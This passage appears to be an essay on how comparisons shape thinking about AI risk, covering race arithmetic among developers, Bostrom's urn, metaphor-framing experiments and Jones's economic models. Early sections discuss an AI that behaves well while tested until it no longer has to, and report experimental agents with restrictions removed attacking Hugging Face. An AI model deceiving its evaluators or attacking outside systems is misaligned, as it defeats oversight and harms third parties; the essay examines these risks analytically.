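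Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can study and fix AI failures only while the systems are too weak to overpower humanity. Once a system is strong enough, they argue, the first serious failure may leave no one to fix it, and developers will have had to rely on methods they could test only on weaker systems. People who think of AI as a product may miss this risk because they assume, without quite noticing, that developers will always be able to learn from failures.

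Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody trusts an AI with important decisions until it has behaved well when less was at stake. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This argument is a good answer to the fear of an AI that is powerful but obtuse. It is weaker against one that understands what its developers want to see and behaves well until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem that developers can address by looking inside a model, using other AI systems to catch it, and relying on safeguards outside it. These methods may work, but a system that can tell when it is being tested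 could pass every earlier trial, so a long record of good behaviour would be less reassuring than it is for a boiler or a drug.

Their answer also assumes that the trials come before the danger, and an incident in the summer of 2026 casts doubt on this. According to Newport, OpenAI gave experimental agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them with poor containment, to do well on a hacking test. The agents then carried out a series of attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm was limited and people could learn from it, which supports trial and error. But it came from an experiment, before any customer had decided to trust those agents.

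The amount of practice developers get could matter as much as whether there is a final test. One critic, commenting online on MIRI's argument, thought an AI takeover would seem about a third as likely if developers had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it became obviously superintelligent. But slow progress today does not guarantee those years. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions.

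Narayanan (2026) makes a similar concession in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers. He defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

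In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommended releasing powerful models openly so that defenders everywhere could use them, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They wanted policymakers to be ready to change course if AI developed differently than they expected. But a developer cannot recall a model's published weights the way a car maker recalls faulty cars.

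## The view that AI is both, because a race takes the choice away from each builder

A company head who is told that nobody has to build the next AI model can answer that somebody else will. Many people who work on AI agree. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the same argument about countries, saying that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

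On this view, AI is a manufactured hazard for developers as a group, because the danger would disappear if all of them stopped. For each developer it is more like an external hazard, because most of the danger would remain whatever that developer did. Fishing crews have a similar problem when too many boats work the same water. Together they can wipe out the fish, but one crew that stays in harbour may save very few.

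### Stopping alone and stopping together

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers are building very capable AI and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. There is no catastrophe only if all five avoid causing one, so the total risk is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 per cent. If one developer stops, the total falls to 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5 per cent. More than four fifths of the original risk remains, even though that developer no longer adds to it. The risk falls to zero only if all five stop.

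Even the small gain from stopping alone depends on nobody else doing the work. When a company stops, its customers still want AI, its researchers look for other jobs, and rivals can buy the chips it would have bought. If a developer's risk grows with the amount of work it does, and the four remaining developers take over a share *s* of the fifth's work, the total risk is 1 − 0.95^(4 + *s*).

| What the developers do | Total risk |
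|---|---|
| All five carry on | 22.6% |
| One stops and nobody takes over its work | 18.5% |
| One stops and rivals take over half its work | 20.6% |
| One stops and rivals take over all its work | 22.6% |
| All five stop | 0% |

Once rivals take over everything, stopping alone achieves nothing, although stopping together would still remove the whole risk.

Anthropic tried a small version of stopping alone in late 2026, when it delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay that announced the delay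 but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so on this view the slowdown would probably have to be international.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The five risks may not be independent. Borretti (2026) observes in *On Inevitability* that the leading companies keep hiring each other's staff and have adopted the same methods at about the same time. If they also shared one undetected flaw, they might all fail together or not at all. In the extreme case, the total risk would be 5 per cent and would remain so even after four of the five companies had stopped.

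Some developers may also be safer than others. Suppose one of the five has a risk of 2 per cent instead of 5, which makes the total 20.2 per cent. If this developer leaves and its rivals take over all its work, the total rises to 22.6 per cent. Leaving lowers the total only if the rivals take over less than about 40 per cent of that work. A safety-minded company can therefore defend staying in the race, provided that it really is safer than its rivals, which every company has a motive to believe about itself.

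Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice had attracted them, and says those companies then became much more interested in it. If this kind of influence cut each rival's risk from 5 to 4 per cent, the total risk would be 16.8 per cent with the careful developer in the race, compared with 18.5 per cent if it left and nobody took over its work.

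But a strong competitor can make its rivals hurry, as Amodei acknowledges. If the careful developer's presence raised each rival's risk from 5 to 6 per cent, the total would be 23.5 per cent, and the world would be safer without that developer even if rivals took over all its work. There is some evidence that competition has this effect. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to use each one. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, but the record does not show what its rivals would have done without Anthropic.

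So far the developers in the example have cared only about the total risk. Real developers may also want the rewards of being first, or fear what a rival would do with them. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe may deter nobody in such a race. In simplified form, let *W* be the value of coming first, *L* the value of coming second, *d* the chance of catastrophe and *C* the harm it would do to each developer. Coming first is worth (1 − *d*)*W* − *dC*, and coming second is worth (1 − *d*)*L* − *dC*. The difference is (1 − *d*)(*W* − *L*). *C* cancels out because a developer suffers the same harm from a catastrophe whether it comes first or second.

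This works only if *d* is the same whether or not the developer goes ahead, which assumes that rivals would take over all its work. If a developer could cut the risk by four percentage points by stopping on its own, as in the second row of the table, it would have to weigh 4 per cent of *C* against the prize, and a large enough catastrophe would outweigh any prize.

Other models leave more room for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both race if they fear a rival's victory more than losing control of AI, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. If they fear losing control enough, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Between these two cases, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause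 too, or the leader may pause while the state behind tries to overtake.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two companies that want only profit. Risk in their model depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, so if two companies are racing level and one pauses, the immediate danger does not fall. Pausing can still be in a company's interest, because a disaster would end the rival's profits too, which gives the rival its own reason to slow down. The companies race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer in their interest once the risk is high enough. A race therefore takes away less of each builder's choice if the others also fear a disaster.

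### Earthquakes, altered viruses and aimed asteroids

Earthquake disasters also have a mixed origin. Nobody causes a great natural earthquake, but people decide where and how to build. Jean-Jacques Rousseau suggested that crowding in Lisbon added to the death toll from the earthquake and tsunami of 1755. In a 1976 article that has become a standard reference, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued that disasters are not natural. *A Dilemma of Language* (Chmutina and von Meding, 2019) takes up the argument with the example of Nepal, where an earthquake killed more than 9,000 people in 2015, although stronger earthquakes elsewhere often do less damage.

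Some researchers want to keep the phrase "natural disaster" because it distinguishes an earthquake from, say, a nuclear accident. Chmutina and von Meding accept that the earthquake is natural, but think the phrase protects officials who tolerate bad planning and poor regulation. Both descriptions can be right, depending on who is using them, because a government can change building rules across a city, while a poor family in an unsafe block can do no more about those rules than about the earthquake.

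An epidemic may start with a pathogen that people have altered. In 2012 two research teams reported altering bird flu viruses so that the viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, partly to learn whether they could acquire this ability in nature. If such a virus escaped and could infect people, those far from the laboratory would experience the outbreak like any other epidemic. They might never learn where it came from. People still dispute whether Covid-19 began in a laboratory.

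In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a worse case, a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. One laboratory's decision not to make it would help very little if thousands of other groups could. An AI race is similar in this respect, but the motives differ. Only a very unusual person would want to release the agent, whereas ordinary ambition and fear of rivals are enough to keep developers building AI.

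Even asteroids can become partly a manufactured hazard, as Ord's point about aiming them suggests. People now call this the deflection dilemma. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro put the chance of an impact that would disrupt civilisation in the next century at one in a few thousand. They noted that somebody could send the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070 with nuclear explosions totalling only about 60 megatons. Once astronomers had catalogued the 2,000 or so asteroids at least a kilometre wide, finding a suitable one and aiming it might take only a few years. Sagan and Ostro thought such misuse was probably much more likely than a natural impact.

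Sagan and Ostro therefore wanted astronomers to catalogue the asteroids, but wanted governments to put off developing ways to deflect them until somebody found one on a collision course with Earth. That would usually leave decades to prepare, though some comets would give only a few months' warning. They accepted that aiming an asteroid would be harder than deflecting one, and that other countries might notice the explosions. Founders Pledge takes a calmer view in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. Governments did not wait, and in 2022 NASA successfully tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid, a method Sagan and Ostro had also warned about.

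Waiting does little harm with asteroids, because an asteroid does not speed up when people wait. Amodei thinks a long wait on AI would be far more harmful, because authoritarian countries would keep building it. He maintains this even in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he calls for slower progress. He also expects carefully built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. The deflection dilemma applies here too, because AI capable of that defence would be dangerous if its developers lost control of it or somebody stole it.

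### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures inventions as balls that people draw from an urn. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, continued invention is extremely likely to devastate civilisation eventually, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Bostrom thinks the hypothesis is unproven, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

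Taken literally, the urn makes invention look like a matter of chance. Nobody can see a ball's colour before drawing it, so nobody is at fault for drawing a black one. Scientists are sometimes surprised in this way. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one.

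He then imagines that the physicists of 1945 had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom would call a catastrophe in that case a failure of coordination if the builders would have waited had they been able to coordinate with their rivals, and bad luck if they would have gone ahead anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in an AI race might accept at least a 10 per cent risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

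Bostrom also revises the urn metaphor. He gives the balls different textures, which offer clues to their colour, and ties some of them together, because one invention leads to another. He replaces the single hand with a "throng of scuffling prospectors" who want gold, glory and citations. In this version, people can try to draw protective inventions before dangerous ones, and luck matters less. But one prospector who withdraws a hand does not stop the others, which makes the revised urn a much better picture of the AI race than the original.

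### "Others will build it anyway"

The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the heads of AI companies are frightened of what they are building (testimony on openparliament.ca). He said they continue partly for money and partly because they think "If we don't do it, somebody else will." Every participant in a race can say this, so accepting it as an excuse for one would excuse them all and leave nobody responsible for a danger that exists only because of what they do together.

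When rivals take over all of a quitter's work, each of the five developers in the illustration can still correctly say that stopping alone would change nothing, but it doesn't follow that stopping together would change nothing. The claim about stopping alone also doesn't settle whether anyone should take part. Axios reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. Anthropic could presumably hire a replacement, but a person can refuse to do something dangerous without expecting the refusal to prevent it.

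Borretti doubts that the claim is true. He counts only two companies at the frontier of AI, both in the same city, and says they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. This leaves out Google, but certainly few developers could take over the work of one that quit. Their small number should make it easier for them to stop together, but it doesn't make stopping alone more effective, because those that remain are rich enough to hire the staff and buy the chips needed to take over the work.

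People who say they build only because their rivals do should be willing to stop when the rivals stop. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, but, as Bostrom notes, they kept working after Germany's defeat. AI companies have not faced that test, but they can show whether they would accept rules that also bind their competitors. Sam Altman has said that slowing down as models become more capable is in everyone's interest. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, points out that OpenAI has also tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

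## Do comparisons change what people judge? The experiments

People who compare AI to an asteroid may want a shield, while those who compare it to leaded petrol may want a regulator. The comparison may cause the preference, in which case some of the disagreement about AI comes from the words people heard first. Or people may choose whichever comparison fits what they already believe. Psychologists can distinguish between these explanations by giving randomly assigned groups the same facts with different descriptions. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

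### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were identical. Asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The others suggested social reform, such as better schools. Only 3 per cent named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, while the vast majority named the figures.

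Four online experiments followed. Changing a single word in the opening sentence was enough to produce a gap of 71 to 54 per cent. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word had no effect, so the word seems to have mattered only as a description of crime. The metaphor also influenced what people wanted to find out. In the beast group, 40 per cent chose to look into the police or prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the virus group. This effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor changes how people understand what they read next, including vague phrases such as "defense systems have weakened".

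Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers could not reproduce the result in four experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version that called crime a "problem", and others that left out the vague phrases. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, 53 per cent of the beast group ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55 per cent of the virus group and 56 per cent of the problem group. The three smaller experiments, one of them in Dutch, also found no effect, though each had less than a one in three chance of detecting a small one.

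Reading about crime at all seemed to matter much more. In the two experiments that asked for people's preferences before and after the report, the share who put enforcement first rose from 58 to 80 per cent in one and from 34 to 58 per cent in the other, whichever word the report used. The question before the report was about large cities in general and the one after it was about a city with a sudden crime problem, which may explain part of the rise.

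Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed the failure on neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five measures that people had ranked. Both teams had counted these programmes as enforcement, as had an earlier group of raters, but a new group in 2014 saw them as closer to social reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified them, and combined part of the data from the largest failed replication with a new experiment of their own. Enforcement was then the first choice of 34 per cent of the beast group and 30 per cent of the virus group. Under the old classification, the virus group had appeared keener on enforcement. They had a reason for the change, but the result is weak evidence because reclassifying one answer reverses it.

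Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53 per cent in the virus group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted this as a success because significantly more than half of all the choices matched the metaphor. But chance would produce a gap this large between the two groups about 8 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was larger, at 22 points, whereas in 2011 the metaphor had appeared to matter more than party.

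*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found an effect in the expected direction among 115 students and graduates. To find it, the researchers had to leave out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, and test only for a difference in the predicted direction. With the original method of counting, the effect was not significant.

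The crime metaphor therefore probably has a small effect, if any, which would fit the wider evidence. Across 91 experiments on political language from 2000 to 2017, metaphorical versions of a text moved opinion by an average of 0.11 standard deviations compared with plain versions, roughly enough to raise support for a policy from 50 to 54 per cent. The average was 0.04 for metaphorical words, but 0.22 when a comparison shaped the whole account, as when a journalist covers an election as a sporting contest. Tegmark's essay, which keeps up an asteroid comparison through thirteen headings, may therefore influence its readers more than a passing use of the word "beast" would.

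### The same harm from people or from nature

An asteroid and a product also differ in whether anybody caused the danger, and there is better evidence that this matters. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments in which participants judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds an oil spill killed, as worse when people had caused it than when nature had. The feelings the event aroused accounted for the difference. Participants also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power when given identical information about the risks.

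People judge a loss caused by humans as more serious than a natural one even when there is no obvious wrongdoer. *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss* compared four causes of the same losses, such as the loss of a herd of elk. People considered a loss most serious when crime or carelessness caused it, only slightly less serious when economic and population growth did, and much less serious when nature did. Of the four causes, growth is probably the closest to a company that builds AI because customers want it.

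Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, asked 185 people, mostly American students, to compare ten pairs of equally severe harms, one natural and one artificial. In each pair, more people preferred the natural harm. For example, 125 would rather break a leg hiking, and 30 in a car accident. More people also preferred burns from lightning to burns from a power line, even though most found the lightning scarier. In seven pairs, more people rated the artificial harm as worse.

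Many of these pairs differ in more than their origin. One compares a dog bite with a stabbing, and another compares lung cancer caused by genes with lung cancer caused by smoking. To check whether these differences explained the preference for natural harms, Rudski and colleagues asked a second group of 91 people about responsibility and outrage. The artificial version caused more outrage in seven of the ten pairs, but the preference remained after they allowed for outrage and responsibility. This check was rough because there were only ten pairs to compare.

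A human cause can also reduce people's concern for a disaster's victims, even if it makes them angrier about the disaster itself. *Donating to disaster victims*, by Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, studied willingness to give after natural and human-caused disasters, both real and invented. *Donate to Help?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that people are less likely to give when a dam fails because corrupt officials built it badly than when a storm destroys it.

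If these findings carry over to AI, people would judge the same catastrophe to be worse when AI is compared to a product than when it is compared to an asteroid. A campaigner who wants to make people angry might therefore do better to compare AI to leaded petrol. That comparison might do less to convince people that a catastrophe is likely, because the students in the lightning study did not consistently judge artificial harms to be more or less likely than natural ones.

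The inference is indirect because those experiments compared events that had different causes, whereas AI has human makers whichever comparison a writer chooses, and most readers know it. Comparing AI to an asteroid could still draw readers' attention away from the makers, but experiments about oil spills and broken legs don't show how often that happens.

### When a shift is a mistake

Siegrist and Sütterlin call the harsher judgement of human-caused harm a bias. That is fair if the question is how much to spend to save a bird, because the loss is the same whatever the cause. But someone who says that poaching a herd of elk is worse than losing it to a hard winter may also be judging the poacher or thinking about the next herd. The cause is relevant to both, so the same shift in judgement can be a mistake in a cost-benefit analysis but reasonable when deciding whom to restrain.

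A different difficulty with the crime experiments is that nobody knows the right answer for Addison. In the first experiment, at least 18% of students would have answered differently if they had read the other metaphor. The metaphor added no facts about the city, so their answers depended on something that should not have mattered, unless they took the metaphor as a hint from somebody who knew Addison. But the experiment cannot show whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both made people's answers worse.

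Researchers can call a shift in judgment an error only if they have something to check it against. Suppose people who have read about an asteroid become more likely to believe that AI will reach a dangerous level on a fixed date, whatever companies decide. That belief is false, and a researcher could measure how many people hold it. If the same people only become more worried, they may have moved closer to the truth or further from it, depending on how dangerous AI is.

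### Korea, Munich and Vietnam

Participants in these experiments spend a few minutes on a problem that will never affect them. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that comparisons influence even officials who argue for months with expert advice. His book *Analogies at War* (1992) draws on declassified documents and interviews with former officials to study the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South.

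The officials had several comparisons available, including Munich in 1938, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Khong thinks the Korean War was the most influential in private. That comparison suggested that South Vietnam was the victim of outside aggression, which American troops could drive back. It also gave reason for caution, because China had entered the Korean War after American forces advanced deep into North Korea.

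Sceptics think that leaders decide first and then look for an analogy to persuade the public. Khong's best reply is that the Korean War analogy helps to explain how the United States intervened in Vietnam, as well as why. President Johnson's administration escalated gradually and rejected heavier attacks on North Vietnam, partly for fear that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea. Officials who only wanted to justify the war would not have needed an analogy that also limited how they fought it.

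George Ball, the second most senior official in the State Department, objected to the analogy at the time, telling his colleagues that South Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, beside a fairly stable government, against an army that had openly crossed a border. South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency. Ball and his colleagues disagreed partly about whether the danger came from outside the country or from within it, which affected whether foreign troops could remove it.

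Khong's evidence from 1965 has no control group. Ball opposed the war and preferred the French comparison, while officials who favoured the war preferred Korea, so their views may have guided their choice of analogy. Still, the case suggests an effect that the crime experiments could not have detected. Those experiments measured a small shift in support between two policies, whereas an analogy that officials use for months can influence how they define the problem, which options they consider and which dangers they fear.

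### From crime and war to AI

Matthijs Maas's review of 55 analogies for the Institute for Law & AI identifies five stages at which a comparison can affect policy on a technology. The first is invention. Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" may have helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled an early model. Comparisons then influence which scholars study a technology and which of its dangers reach the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines succeeded partly by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".

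At the fourth stage, officials choose among policies. The review warns that legislators who take the word "product" literally may turn to product-safety law, which can miss dangers that arise while a developer is still building a system. The product view in its wider sense is about the decision to build, so calling AI a product could lead to rules that come too late to serve that view's purpose. The fifth stage takes place in legislatures and courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators called these systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their work, while others compared them to an inspector who only measures each picture. The companies look like copyists under the first description but may have done nothing unlawful under the second.

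These examples are mostly historical, and some have the same weakness as Khong's, because people with an interest in the outcome chose the comparison. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, offers a more consistent way to study such choices. He sorted 685 metaphors from a database into common themes, checked them against 82 studies of political language, and arrived at 49 standard frames that researchers can look for in debates about AI. This could show which comparisons politicians use and which they avoid, but not whether the comparisons change anybody's mind. Stone also cites the crime experiments as evidence that metaphors can overcome fixed political biases, but the later results don't support a claim that strong.

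None of the experiments described above is about AI. To test the effect of comparisons directly, researchers could give everyone the same evidence and the same probability of catastrophe, then compare AI with an asteroid for one group, leaded petrol for another, an arms race for a third and nothing for a fourth. They could ask how bad the danger is, who is responsible and what governments should do. They should also ask factual questions, such as whether the danger would remain if every developer stopped, because only questions with correct answers could show that a comparison had misled people. To have a good chance of detecting a gap like the one between patrols and education, they would need more than 600 people in each group.

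### Two remedies

One remedy is to use several comparisons at once, so that each makes up for what another leaves out. People made leaded petrol, unlike an asteroid, and nuclear weapons involve governments that fear falling behind their enemies, which leaded petrol does not. But none of the three can form plans of its own, so a person could consider them all carefully and still overlook the feature of AI that worries MIRI most. People can also consider several comparisons and keep the one they preferred at the start. The officials of 1965 had at least three to choose from and kept their favourite despite knowing the main objections to it.

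A little experimental evidence suggests that seeing alternatives is not enough to stop a comparison from influencing people. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found that the beast and virus metaphors still influenced people who were shown a list of possible remedies. This evidence is weak because Steen and colleagues failed to reproduce the study, and because it listed remedies rather than comparisons.

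The other remedy is to reason from mechanisms instead of comparisons. The earlier calculations for five rival developers, for example, depend only on how much risk each developer adds and how much of a developer's work its rivals take over if it quits, so anyone who disagrees can say which step is wrong.

The usual objection to giving up comparisons is that people have no neutral language for describing mechanisms. Thibodeau and Boroditsky made a similar complaint about the "problem" version of the crime report, which lacked a metaphor but also differed from the others in vividness and emotional force. Technical discussions of AI also use words that imply comparisons, such as "race", "agent" and "learning". Maas adds in a review that lawyers would find comparisons especially hard to give up, because courts extend old rules to new cases by analogy, which is often easier than writing new law.

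A more serious difficulty is that a mechanism shows what a result depends on, but not the numbers. Whether stopping together would work depends on how likely rivals are to keep an agreement, and nobody can work that out from the design of a chip. The best evidence is how well governments and companies have kept earlier agreements, such as arms treaties. This is another comparison, but it only has to support one step of the argument, and people can check whether the treaties resemble an AI agreement in the ways that matter for that step.

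## Spending against a given risk or choosing how much risk to run: two economic models

A government that learns of an approaching asteroid has to decide how much to spend on deflecting it. With AI, people also have to decide how much of the danger to create, because the systems that might kill them might also make them richer and cure their diseases. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has used much the same mathematics to model how much society spends on protection against a risk it already faces and how much risk it chooses to take.

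### Buying protection

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP by staying at home and closing businesses in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. Many experts think an AI catastrophe in the next decade or two is at least that likely, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

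The amount people gave up to avoid deaths from Covid may not have been the right amount. Jones and two colleagues had earlier calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 per cent of a year's output to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent. Jones's case for spending on AI safety therefore relies mainly on the value of a statistical life, which is how much a society will pay, per death avoided, for small cuts in the risk of death. American government agencies use a value of about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person.

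That is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000. But the payment would protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, and people could spread it over the time before the danger arrives. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, or 5 to 6 per cent of output.

This would be the price of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it. In Jones's model, people divide their income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. The chance of extinction is *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth *V*, which they discount slightly by a factor *β* because it lies in the future. Society chooses *x* to maximise

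*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*

where *u*(*c*) is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from consumption. The best *x* is the one at which *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*. The left side is what people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the cut in the chance of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future it protects.

Jones's baseline is a 1 per cent risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can at most halve the risk, and spending a whole year's output would cut it by a quarter, to 0.75 per cent. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of its output on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the result.

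| Assumption | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The average is slightly misleading because each run calculates the best budget for a society that knows how large the risk is and how well spending works, while a real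 government has to choose one budget without knowing either.

Even the low end of these results is a large sum. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1 per cent of American output at more than $310 billion a year and said the right amount was far above current spending. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggested that a third of 1 per cent, or about $100 billion, was easy to justify.

### Choosing how long to run AI

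Jones had asked an earlier question in a paper that a journal published in 2024. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, lets society decide how much AI to use in the first place. It runs AI for *T* years. In each of those years consumption grows at a rate *g*, and there is a chance *δ* that AI kills everyone. By the end, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that people are still alive is e^(−*δT*). Jones counts extinction as zero utility, so society chooses *T* to maximise

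e^(−*δT*) · *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Running AI a little longer does two things. It reduces the chance of survival at the rate *δ*, which costs *δu*(*c*). It also raises consumption by *gc*, and survivors value that at *u*′(*c*)*gc*. Society should stop when the cost catches up with the benefit:

*δu*(*c*) = *u*′(*c*)*gc*, or *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*) = *g*/*δ*

The left side of the last equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is roughly $40,000. The right side is growth per unit of risk. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, *g*/*δ* is 10. Since 6 is less than 10, society should run AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

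How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Suppose utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If today's consumption is 1 and today's utility is 6, then *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*. Since *u*′(*c*)*c* is always 1, the stopping rule becomes 6 + ln *c* = 10. Consumption has to grow about 55-fold to bring ln *c* to 4, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent a year. The chance of extinction during those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

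A standard economic model implies that society should accept a one in three chance of killing everybody, which is startling, but this result depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

The result also changes if the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, *γ*, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. Jones also considers 2 and 3. When *γ* is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which starts at 6 and stays below 7 however rich people become. People already have most of the utility that consumption can give them, so they have little reason to risk their lives for more. Society runs AI for 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57 per cent, and accepts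 a 4 per cent risk. When *γ* is 3, society stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2 per cent risk.

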